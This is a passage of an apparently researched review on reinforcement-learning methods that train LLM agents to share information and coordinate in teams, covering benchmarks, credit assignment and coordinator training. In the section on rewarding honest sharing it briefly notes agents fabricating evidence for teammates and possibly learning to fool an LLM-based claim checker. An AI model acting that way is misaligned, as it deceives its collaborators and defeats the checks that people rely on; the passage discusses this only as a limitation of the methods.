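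### What changed in the conversations

After training, agents disclosed more of their private facts. On HiddenBench, the share disclosed rose from 68.5 to 74.3 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5 to 33.9 percent for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9 to 15.3 percent for Gemma. Qwen3-8B also disclosed more in its first message (69 percent, up from 61.1), when teammates still had time to use the information.

These figures come from word matching, which probably misses many paraphrases. Before training, Qwen3-4B appeared to disclose about a third as many facts as Qwen3-8B, yet their teams made the correct choice equally often. The change within each model with training is more informative than the difference between models.

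In one Silo-Bench example, four agents each had four words and had to count how often "delta" appeared in total. The untrained agents announced their counts without showing their words and agreed on 18, although there were only 16 words. In the trained team, one agent still miscounted, claiming to have no deltas, but it also listed its words: delta, delta, beta, epsilon. The list allowed a teammate to notice the mistake, and the team reached the correct total of five. On Silo-Bench as a whole, the share of Qwen3-8B agents that listed all their data rose from 55.3 to 65.4 percent.

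Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini label failures using the MAST categories, in conversations from all three models on HiddenBench, SplitQA and MathChat.

| Failure | Before training (% of conversations) | After CoSIR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any coordination failure | 67.8 | 62.0 |
| Proceeding without clarification | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| Ignoring other agents' input | 26.3 | 22.8 |
| Withholding information | 18.5 | 18.7 |
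| Missing or incomplete checks | 51.3 | 45.9 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 18.5 | 22.4 |
| Repeating steps | 85.1 | 85.6 |

CoSIR rewards agents for asking for clarification and using what teammates tell them, and they did both more often. But they became somewhat worse at recognising when to stop, and the average number of failure types per conversation fell only slightly, from 3.29 to 3.20.

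The rise in disclosure can be consistent with the figure for withholding because disclosure is a count of specific facts, while withholding is a judgement about a whole conversation. A conversation in which agents share three of four facts instead of two may still be judged to contain withholding. The count of facts is the better guide to how much agents shared, but the MAST result indicates that many discussions remained incomplete.

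### Training without a complete table

CoSIR's gains are modest, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The researchers also did not separately test the rewards for sharing, asking for and using information. In the Among Us experiment, much of the benefit came from training agents to listen, and the same could be true of CoSIR.

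A developer would also want to know whether training works better than a good set of discussion rules. The structured discussion tested by Li and colleagues greatly helped GPT-4.1 on HiddenBench, and the four instructions added by Sun and colleagues recovered part of the loss on the split puzzles, but Chen and colleagues did not compare CoSIR with either. Smaller models may follow such rules less well, and training might help them follow the rules better, so combining the two would be worth testing.

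The most serious limit is that the evaluator must be able to list every possible state of the world, which nobody can do for a software fault or a medical case. Other researchers have replaced the evaluator with a language model's own probabilities, which requires only a known answer during training. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained single agents to play Twenty Questions. They rewarded each question by how much it raised the log of the probability that the agent gave to the secret word, with no penalty when it fell. Qwen3-4B's success rate on new words rose from 13.3 percent to 33.7 percent, compared with 24.4 percent when training rewarded only the outcome. The result held up when a different model answered the questions.

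A model's probabilities change as it trains, so the same question may earn a different reward later. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model. It rewards an agent for reading evidence that raises the probability the frozen copy gives to the known answer.

Neither method shows how to reward honest sharing between teammates. In Twenty Questions, the agent can trust the simulated user's answers, but a teammate rewarded for raising the probability of the right answer could make up evidence, as the crewmates did. The training software could prevent this without a complete table by comparing each agent's claims with the documents it gave that agent. If the claims are in ordinary prose, though, another language model would probably have to make that comparison, and agents might learn to write claims that it wrongly accepts.

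## Training one model to improve a group

Researchers tested MAPoRL and MAGRPO agents with the partners they had trained with, or with copies of those partners. Pairing the agents with unfamiliar partners would test their collaborative ability more strictly, because it would expose habits that suit only one partner.

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set this problem as a challenge for AI research. They call it ad hoc teamwork, meaning collaboration without a chance to coordinate in advance. Their example is a group of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They do not know which of them has a phone or can run fast, and they do not all speak the same language. Someone trained in first aid should examine the cyclist, unless another turns out to be a doctor.

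They also propose a way to compare two agents. An experimenter draws a task and a team that can do it, removes one member at random, and runs the task once with each candidate as the replacement. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool of tasks and partners. The procedure measures an individual through team scores, but it also favours a candidate that is better at the task, even one that ignores its teammates.

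### Why agents trained together can fail with strangers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but another pair will probably settle on a different one. Agents from separate pairs match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. An agent playing with a stranger does better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

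Their training method, other-play, pairs an agent with a copy that sees the interchangeable parts of a game under shuffled labels, so an arbitrary agreement, such as always pulling the third lever, stops working. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by a standard method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the average with unfamiliar agents to 15.32 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged.

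Twenty people from a board game club also played with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a conventionally trained one. The conventional agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed, so scores with near-identical partners are evidently a poor predictor of scores with unfamiliar ones.

Language models might find this easier, since they all learned language and many human conventions from similar text. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in Hanabi. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored in between, without the collapse seen in the older agents. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from only two models.

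They also trained Qwen3-4B on Hanabi moves that a language model had rated. Teams of ten copies of the trained model then played the number-guessing game that Riedl had used to study coordination. The teams won 73.0 and 71.5 percent of games in two runs, compared with 61.0 and 60.5 percent before training. Practice at one cooperative game helped with another, but the partners were still copies of the same model.

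Training with varied partners is a more direct way to prepare an agent for strangers. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent with some partners that follow one fixed convention and others that can switch between several. The agent has to find out what its partner can do and steer the partner towards the best convention they can both follow. It outperformed existing methods when the test partners were compatible with more than one convention. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) argues that language models need cooperation skills that transfer to new partners, because joint training assumes a fixed team, while agents on a network often belong to different owners.

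### What a model is worth to a group

Training a model to be useful to a group requires some measure of its usefulness. In *Compositional RL*, Feng and colleagues use the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Imagine the models joining an empty group one at a time, with each receiving credit for the change in the group's score when it joins. A model's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. If *v*(*S*) is the score of group *S*, and there are *n* models, the value of model *i* is

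φᵢ = Σₛ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not contain *i*, including the empty one.

Suppose models A and B are near duplicates, while C correctly answers some questions that they miss. Alone, A and B each answer 60 percent of questions correctly, and C answers 30 percent. A and B together still get 60 percent, but adding C to either or both of them raises the score to 80 percent.

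| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28.3 | 28.3 | 23.3 |

The three values add up to the full group's 80 points. Calculating them requires a score for every possible group of the *n* models, or 2ⁿ scores, and each score requires running a multi-model system on a whole test set. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate each model's value as the full group's score minus the group's score without that model. This leave-one-out estimate takes only *n* + 1 scores.

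In the example, leave-one-out gives C 20 points and A and B none, because A and B can each replace the other. It ranks C first, although C has the lowest Shapley value. Leave-one-out is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to drop one model from an existing team. The zeros for A and B would be a poor reason to drop both, because that would lower the group's score by 50 points.

Feng and colleagues checked the estimate against the exact value in 64 cases from a pool of four models. The correlation was 0.66 and the rank correlation was only 0.42, so the estimate tracks the exact value less closely than they say. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, mostly with teams of GPT-5.4 agents. On office tasks where two agents had the same role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

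In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate the Shapley value by using a language model to trace which agents supplied the content of the final answer in a single run. With three agents answering medical questions, this took 86 percent fewer model calls than the exact calculation and gave similar rankings. They also found that an agent that only merged and formatted other agents' work could get little credit even though its mistakes could ruin the result.

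A model's value also depends on what the group's score measures. Lu and colleagues studied a medical team in which every agent ran on GPT-5 mini. Replacing the "specialist" agent's model slightly lowered the team's diagnostic accuracy, but it raised the team's score on medical ethics questions more than replacing any other agent's model did.

### Solo scores as a guide to group value

Feng and colleagues compared models' solo scores with their leave-one-out values in five pools of three to eight models. They used 12 datasets and 12 collaboration methods, which they sorted into three families: routing questions to models, exchanging text, and training models or other components to work together. The two measures had no statistically significant relation in 12 of the 15 combinations of pool and family. The other three correlations were weak, at 0.29 or less. The relation was not significant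 in any of the nine combinations involving the larger general-purpose models.

This result is a good reason not to assemble a team from the top of a leaderboard, but it does not show that ability is irrelevant. A strong model gets a low leave-one-out score when another model in the pool can do the same work, as with A and B. The comparison also mixes easy and hard datasets. On an easy dataset, every model scores well alone and none can add much to the group. Mixing the datasets could therefore hide a positive relation between ability and contribution among models answering the same questions. Ranking the models within each dataset would be a fairer test.

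### Why the score without the model cancels out

Compositional reinforcement learning (C-RL), a training method from Feng and colleagues, places one model in a group and trains only that model, keeping its partners' weights fixed. After the group answers a question, everything the trained model wrote for that question receives the same reward, the score of the group's answer. The model can therefore receive full reward for a wrong answer that helped its partners, and no reward for a right answer that the group rejected.

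The aim is to maximise the model's leave-one-out value, which is the group's score minus *b*, the score its partners would get without it. C-RL does not need to run the partners alone on every question, because it uses the group-relative advantage, which compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same question.

Suppose a group makes four attempts at a programming problem and earns rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for a mean of 0.5. Suppose also that the partners alone would have scored *b* = 0.25.

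| Attempt | Group's reward | Reward minus its mean (0.5) | Reward minus *b* | Reward minus *b*, minus its mean (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Subtracting *b* lowers every reward by 0.25, so it also lowers their mean by 0.25, and the distance of each reward from the mean stays the same. In symbols, with *R*ⱼ for the reward of attempt *j* and μ for the mean reward,

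(*R*ⱼ − *b*) − (μ − *b*) = *R*ⱼ − μ.

The standard deviation does not change either, so dividing by it makes no difference. Any *b* cancels if it is the same for all four attempts.

This saves much computation, but it also means that C-RL gives the model the same training signal as an ordinary team reward. The Shapley value motivates the method but does not affect any update. The reward also does not distinguish a model that helps its partners from one that solves more problems by itself.

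When Park and colleagues warned against fixed partners in *MAPoRL*, they meant partners that collaborate with a set probability whatever the model does. C-RL's partners have fixed weights, but they read the model's answers during a debate and can revise their own. Feng and colleagues did not also train the partners, so their experiments cannot show whether doing so would work better.

### Results with three larger partners

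The trained model was Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Its partners were gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, all larger than Qwen. They worked together under three protocols:

- In LLM-Blender, every model proposes an answer, a ranker orders the proposals, and a "fuser" merges the best three.
- In Multiagent Debate, the models answer separately, then revise after reading each other's answers.
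- SLM-MUX runs the models in parallel, takes three answers from each, and produces a final answer from them.

The eight tasks covered graduate-level science, theorems, multilingual questions, cultural knowledge, chemistry, drug design, writing fast code for graphics processors (KernelBench), and ranking genes by their effects in laboratory screens (AssayBench). Feng and colleagues trained Qwen separately for each task and protocol. Each run took about 30 hours on 24 high-end processors.

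They compared C-RL with GRPO and DAPO, which rewarded Qwen's own correct answers, and with imitation of the group's most successful transcripts. They also compared it with an untrained Qwen whose prompt described the group and how it worked. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks, as percentages of the maximum.

| Qwen's preparation | Qwen alone | LLM-Blender group | Debate group | SLM-MUX group |
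|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Description in the prompt | 49.8 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Solo training (GRPO) | 52.6 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Solo training (DAPO) | 52.0 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Imitation of successful groups | 52.4 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| C-RL | 52.3 to 54.7 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 |

C-RL gave the best group score in 21 of the 24 settings and tied for best in another. It improved on the untrained model in all 24, with average gains of 4.8 points under LLM-Blender, 4.0 in debate and 5.4 under SLM-MUX. These averages are fairly reliable, since the 95 percent confidence interval for each lies above the untrained score, but that is true of only 11 of the 24 individual results. In debate, C-RL beat solo training by 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error.

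The description in the prompt required no training, yet it raised the group's average by 1.6, 2.1 and 1.4 points, or between a quarter and a half of C-RL's gain. Under LLM-Blender and SLM-MUX, it helped about as much as solo training. It did not help on every task, and it lowered the debate group's KernelBench score from 15.5 to 13.9. A developer could still try it before training a model.

Solo training sometimes made Qwen better alone but worse for the group. On the multilingual questions, DAPO raised Qwen's solo score from 75.8 to 82.0 but lowered the SLM-MUX group's score from 85.6 to 82.0, a drop of 18 of 500 questions. This is possibly because solo training made Qwen's repeated answers more uniform, including the wrong ones, and the protocol treated that uniformity as a sign of confidence. In most settings, solo training improved the group. It did so in 21 of 24 settings with DAPO and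 19 with GRPO.

### New tasks, protocols and partners

Feng and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over to new tasks. They took models trained on theorems and drug design and gave their LLM-Blender groups two unfamiliar sets of questions. On olympiad mathematics, C-RL raised the group's score by 7.5 points, while solo training lowered it by 20 points with GRPO and 25 with DAPO. On computational biology, C-RL raised the score by 4.8 points and DAPO left it unchanged. The sets had only 40 olympiad problems and 103 biology questions, so C-RL's gains amount to about three and five extra correct answers. The losses from solo training in mathematics were larger, at eight problems with GRPO and ten with DAPO.

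The paper also tests models trained under LLM-Blender in two unfamiliar protocols. Mixture-of-Agents passes proposals through several rounds before combining them, and Heterogeneous Swarms searches for a good arrangement of models and roles. On KernelBench, the groups gained 9.6 points under Mixture-of-Agents and 6.3 under Heterogeneous Swarms. C-RL also helped on AssayBench under both protocols, though GRPO did slightly better there under Mixture-of-Agents. These results are some of the most relevant evidence so far, because cultivating collaboration means improving an agent "regardless of the framework". However, they cover only two tasks, and the models had trained on both.

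In another experiment, Feng and colleagues replaced the partners with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 and trained Qwen again under LLM-Blender. C-RL raised the group's KernelBench score from 17.4 to 25.4 and its AssayBench score from 4.4 to 5.5. Every other method lowered the AssayBench score. This shows that a fairly small model can learn to help much stronger ones. However, all three partners are older than the leading models of late 2026.

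Qwen had trained with these partners, so the result does not show that it could work with unfamiliar models. Feng and colleagues report no test in which they changed the partners without retraining Qwen, such as moving the Qwen trained with the open models directly into the group of proprietary models.

### A better collaborator or a better problem solver

C-RL raised Qwen's solo score by 5.3 points on average, more than the 4.7 points it added to the groups. On graduate-level science, the version trained under LLM-Blender scored 20.2 points higher when working alone. The groups' gain may therefore come from better solo answers, better collaboration or both. Feng and colleagues, however, conclude that C-RL teaches general collaboration skills, and they describe its effect on solo performance as a by-product.

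Some of the changes in Qwen's answers could reflect either kind of improvement. On a question about what happens when aromatic nitro compounds are mixed with sodium hydroxide, untrained Qwen chose the wrong option in an answer of 34,350 characters, and the group was wrong too. After C-RL, Qwen chose the right option in 4,059 characters, and the group was right too. The shorter answer is easier for other models to use, but Qwen also got the chemistry right.

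To separate the two, we can break down the group's score on questions that are marked right or wrong. It equals Qwen's solo score, plus the questions that Qwen gets wrong alone but the group gets right ("rescue"), minus those that Qwen gets right alone but the group gets wrong ("drag"). Drag fell under all three protocols, for example from 5.1 to 3.6 percent of questions in debate. This is a sign of better collaboration, since the group lost fewer of Qwen's correct answers. But rescue also fell under LLM-Blender and in debate, where it went from 14.4 to 11.1 percent. That is natural when Qwen makes fewer mistakes to rescue, but it means that the group's score improved less than Qwen's solo score. The group's score improved more only under SLM-MUX.

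The SLM-MUX results are also the best evidence that C-RL does more than improve Qwen's own answers. Under this protocol, Qwen averaged 52.3 percent alone after C-RL and 52.6 percent after GRPO, but its group averaged 64.6 percent with C-RL and 60.3 percent with GRPO. On theorems, Qwen scored lower alone after C-RL than after GRPO (55.2 against 60.8 percent), but its group scored higher (67.2 against 58.8 percent). In three of the 24 settings, C-RL improved the group without improving Qwen's solo score. On KernelBench, for example, the SLM-MUX group's score rose from 11.2 to 20.1 while Qwen's solo score fell from 10.3 to 9.4.

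In debate, by contrast, better solo answers could account for the group's whole gain from C-RL. GRPO raised Qwen's solo score by 4.2 points and the debate group's by 2.9, about 70 percent as much. C-RL raised them by 6.0 and 4.0, a similar ratio. This counts against the idea that C-RL teaches general collaboration skills, because debate is where models most clearly have to respond to each other. Under SLM-MUX, Qwen may instead have learned to give answers that suit how the protocol combines them. The tests with unfamiliar protocols used only models trained under LLM-Blender, so they do not show whether the SLM-MUX advantage would carry over to other protocols.

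The experiment lacks a control version of Qwen that has never trained in a group but solves problems alone as well as the C-RL version. For each task, the experimenters could choose a solo-trained version with the same score as the C-RL version, then put each in the same group. As Lu and colleagues point out, replacing an agent's model preserves the agent's role and connections, whereas removing the agent also changes how the group works. If the group with the C-RL version still did better, that version's own problem-solving ability could not easily explain the difference. Running the same comparison with partners that neither version had met would come close to the test that Stone and colleagues proposed, but would not favour the better problem solver as their test does.

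## Training only the coordinator

In the C-RL experiments, the trained model was one member of a group with a fixed protocol. Other researchers train only the coordinator, which calls the other agents, combines their results, and in some systems also divides up the work. The other agents, the workers, keep their original weights. Papers call the coordinator an orchestrator, a leader or a main agent. AgentVerse also used a model to choose the experts, but that model had not been trained to choose well.

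*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this work. An orchestration trace is a graph of the events in a run. It branches where agents start working in parallel and merges where their results are combined. Zhang lists five decisions a coordinator could learn: when to create an agent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop.

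### One episode in the Kimi agent swarm

*SwarmBench* (2026) defines an *agent swarm* as a system in which a coordinator creates its workers during the run, gives each a role, a model, tools and instructions, and can run them in parallel. Moonshot AI trained a coordinator for such a system and described the method in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

Suppose a user asks for the opening hours of 30 museums in three cities. The coordinator sees the request, its standing instructions and a list of tools. Some of the tools let it search, open web pages and run code itself. Two more let it delegate. One creates a type of worker with a name and standing instructions, and the other assigns a task. The coordinator might create a "museum researcher" and assign three tasks at once, one for each city. Each worker searches on its own and returns a single message when it finishes. The coordinator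 reads that message but not the searches behind it. If a museum is missing, the coordinator can look it up or assign another task before writing the answer.

The reward arrives only after that answer. Training then changes the probability of the text the coordinator wrote, including its instructions to the workers. The workers' messages count as observations, like the contents of a web page, so training does not make them more or less likely. The workers run on saved earlier versions of the model, which stay fixed.

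Freezing the workers removes the need to divide the reward among several learners, but the coordinator's reward still depends on the workers' mistakes. If a worker copies down the wrong hours, the coordinator receives less reward than its clear instructions deserve.

### A bonus for delegating that fades away

Moonshot's researchers describe two ways this training can go wrong. In "serial collapse", the coordinator does everything itself. In "spurious parallelism", it creates many workers without dividing the task sensibly. They address both problems with a reward in three parts:

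reward = λ₁ × creation + λ₂ × completion + result.

The first part of the reward is for creating workers, the second is for subtasks that workers finish, and the third is for the answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end only the answer affects the reward. The sharing bonus in the helping game worked only while it stayed in place. Here the trainers remove the bonuses for delegation and rely on the coordinator to keep delegating where it improves the result.

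They also limit "critical steps", a measure of how long a run takes when workers operate in parallel. If the coordinator takes *m*ₜ steps in stage *t* and worker *i* takes *w*ᵢ,ₜ, the total is

Σₜ (*m*ₜ + maxᵢ *w*ᵢ,ₜ).

If each museum takes one step, a single agent needs 30 steps. Three workers with ten museums each need 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, but if one worker gets 20 museums and the others get five each, the number of critical steps rises to 21. The limit therefore encourages an even division of the work but not fewer steps overall, because the three workers still take 30 steps between them.

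The training tasks involved searches and documents too large for one agent to handle within its limits. The researchers say the prompts for these tasks did not tell the model to work in parallel. But the tool description in their evaluation settings says the coordinator can launch several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". That instruction may therefore have caused some of the parallel work in the tests.

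The table gives the main results as percentages.

| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

Most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp came from overcoming the single agent's limited context, the amount of text it can handle at once. The ordinary single agent failed any question that required more than that. When it could discard its history and continue, the swarm's lead shrank to 3.5 points. The large gain on Moonshot's own test is unsurprising because Moonshot designed the tasks to suit parallel work.

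Speed is a clearer benefit. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. According to Moonshot's Kimi announcement, the coordinator can direct up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training the coordinator. That would require testing an untrained coordinator with the same tools and workers, and *Kimi K2.5* gives no test score for one. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, but the researchers switched from small workers to larger ones along the way, which could also have raised accuracy.

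### A leader that judges other models' answers

*How to Train a Leader* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) does report results for an untrained coordinator. Three workers (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an untrained copy of Qwen2.5 7B) each answer the whole question. The leader, Qwen2.5 7B, reads their reasoning and writes its own answer, but does not divide the work. In the tests, the workers then read the leader's answer and revised their own, for five rounds in all.

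The researchers first trained the leader on examples of a model correcting itself. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on first-round answers that the workers had written in advance. The leader received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for correct formatting. The researchers left out questions on which at least three-quarters of the workers' answers were right, which gave the leader more practice at overruling the workers.

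The next table shows Qwen's accuracy alone and then with the workers, on general knowledge (MMLU), varied reasoning problems (BBH) and mathematics (MATH).

| Qwen's training | MMLU, alone → with workers (%) | BBH, alone → with workers (%) | MATH, alone → with workers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 → 73.1 | 73.3 → 76.4 | 66.6 → 69.7 |
| Solo reinforcement learning | 74.2 → 74.2 | 79.1 → 78.3 | 71.2 → 72.9 |
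| As leader | 75.7 → 78.2 | 85.5 → 88.2 | 72.9 → 76.2 |

Most of the improvement is in Qwen's own problem-solving. On BBH, training Qwen as a leader raised the team's score by 11.8 points and Qwen's solo score by 12.2. The workers helped the trained leader about as much as the untrained one on BBH and MATH, and their contribution clearly grew only on MMLU, from −0.3 to 2.5 points. Because the trained leader does better with the workers than without them, Estornell and colleagues conclude that it has learned to evaluate their answers. But on BBH and MATH, the untrained leader also did better with them.

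Leader training compares more favourably with solo training. Adding workers to the solo-trained model improved its scores little or not at all, and lowered its score on BBH. Training Qwen as a leader improved its own answers and preserved its ability to benefit from other models' answers.

Another control tests whether such training teaches a model to use partners or only to revise drafts, a question *MAPoRL* left open. A Qwen model trained to revise its own answers scored 76.2, 85.7 and 72.0 percent on the three tests, 2 to 4.2 points below the leader with its mixed team. A leader trained with three copies of Qwen as workers did better than the self-revising model in mathematics (76.7 percent) but worse on the other two tests. Much of the benefit of having partners therefore seems to come from using different models. Extra computation probably does not explain the advantage of the leader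 with the mixed team, since it also did best when every method could generate at most 40 responses per question and take a majority vote.

### What fixed workers cost

Keeping the workers fixed reduces the compute needed for training, but it may limit the team. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, tested this with a main agent that plans and a worker that searches the web, both starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their method, M-GRPO, trains both models, but one of their baselines freezes the worker and trains only the main agent after an initial stage that mainly taught the required output format.

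The main agent's reward is 90 percent correctness and 10 percent formatting. The worker's reward is 10 percent formatting, 40 percent the correctness of the main agent's answer, and 50 percent a language model's rating of the worker's report. A well-formatted report rated 0.8 earns 0.9 if the main agent's answer is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. Hong and colleagues explain that relying too much on the team's result would penalise good reports for the main agent's mistakes, while relying too much on the rating would reward reports that don't help the team.

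Training both agents gave better results on all three web research benchmarks than training only the coordinator and keeping the worker frozen. This suggests that a good coordinator cannot fully make up for a worker that never improves. It does not show that the worker became a better partner, because the worker may only have become better at searching. During training, the pair with a frozen worker earned higher rewards than a single trained agent with the worker's tools. This comparison is less reliable, because the single agent had a separate preparatory stage and half as many processors.

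Trainers can also freeze the main model and train its helpers. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) covers this approach. In QAgent, for example, a search agent earns a reward when a frozen model answers correctly using the documents the agent found. This trains the helper to be useful to another model, but only one whose weights never change.

### What the coordinator learns and the workers do not

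The Kimi reward most directly targets the skill of knowing when to delegate, which is hard to learn from results alone. If a team succeeds after the coordinator creates a worker, the coordinator might have succeeded without one. Zhang points out that estimating the difference requires either runs from the same point with and without the worker, or further assumptions.

The coordinator also has to write instructions that a worker can follow without having seen the conversation. In a demonstration by Moonshot, the coordinator analysed 24 hours of video game footage in 32 files. When it later asked a worker for a short clip, it specified the subtask well, giving the source file, the start and end times, where to save the clip and which command to use. But *Kimi K2.5* does not measure whether training improved such instructions. The decision to delegate was also not entirely the coordinator's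 own, because in its recorded reasoning it cited an instruction file that told it to use parallel workers for large videos.

Stopping has received the least attention. In a collection of 84 papers and other sources, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a coordinator to stop. Coordinators may still learn something about stopping, since the main agent in M-GRPO can choose to stop and its final reward partly depends on that choice. Neither that reward nor Kimi's measures whether the expected benefit of another round justifies the resources it would use.

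Training only the coordinator does not improve the workers. A Kimi worker that receives an ambiguous task has no tool for asking what it means. It sends only one message, at the end, so if it finds something another worker needs, that worker can't learn of it until the coordinator reads the message and passes it on. A coordinator could learn to work around poor communicators, for example by asking a worker for the connector type it saw instead of its estimate of a match. But the same workers would communicate as badly as before on a team without that coordinator.

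These limits matter less when the coordinator is the weak point. In later runs of the two-feature coding tasks, most remaining failures in teams with a lead happened because the lead combined the work badly, so training only the lead could help.

### Whether this counts as cultivation

A trained coordinator partly meets the definition of cultivation in *AIT Academy*. Its skill is in its weights, so it could in principle keep that skill in other software. But the definition also requires the skill to work "regardless of the framework", and these experiments provide little evidence that it does.

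Estornell and colleagues trained a separate leader for each team they tested, so their results do not show how well a leader would work with unfamiliar workers. Moonshot tested only one arrangement, in which a coordinator assigns tasks and workers report back once. Zhang argues that a harness determines what a model sees and what it can do, so a model trained in one harness may behave differently in another. The model trained with C-RL did transfer somewhat to unfamiliar protocols, but it was an ordinary group member rather than a coordinator.

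The workers are also unusually obedient. They accept any task, have no competing work and report what they find. For the coordinator, using them is much like using a search engine that understands long requests. A coordinator trained with them gets no practice with a partner that often fails to share what it knows, as o3 did in the helping game, or with an agent from another company that has reasons to refuse.

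A fair test would keep the trained coordinator fixed and replace its workers with models from another developer. It would then let the workers ask questions, decline tasks and contact each other. The same test should be run on an untrained version of the coordinator and on a version trained to work alone that solves problems as well as the trained coordinator does. If the trained coordinator kept its lead over both, it would have a general skill at directing others. A developer would still need to test separately whether it could work as an equal partner or take instructions well.

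### What laboratories have disclosed

Zhang examines products from Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that only Moonshot has disclosed training a product's coordinator with reinforcement learning. Moonshot's account is detailed enough to identify the method but not to reproduce it. Moonshot later raised the limits to 300 workers and 4,000 steps in Kimi K2.6. Zhang treats these figures as evidence about the product, not about how Moonshot trained the model.

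OpenAI's material on Codex describes software agents working in parallel, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes built-in and custom sub-agents. According to Zhang, neither company discloses whether it trains its models to coordinate. Anthropic has described sixteen Claude agents building a C compiler together over roughly 2,000 sessions. This shows that the models could sustain a large joint project in that set-up, but it doesn't show where the ability came from.

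Zhang's survey covers material up to 4 May 2026, so it does not cover the system cards of the leading models of late 2026. A company may train a model for teamwork without saying so publicly. It may also sell a multi-agent product that relies on a good prompt and the model's general skill with tools.
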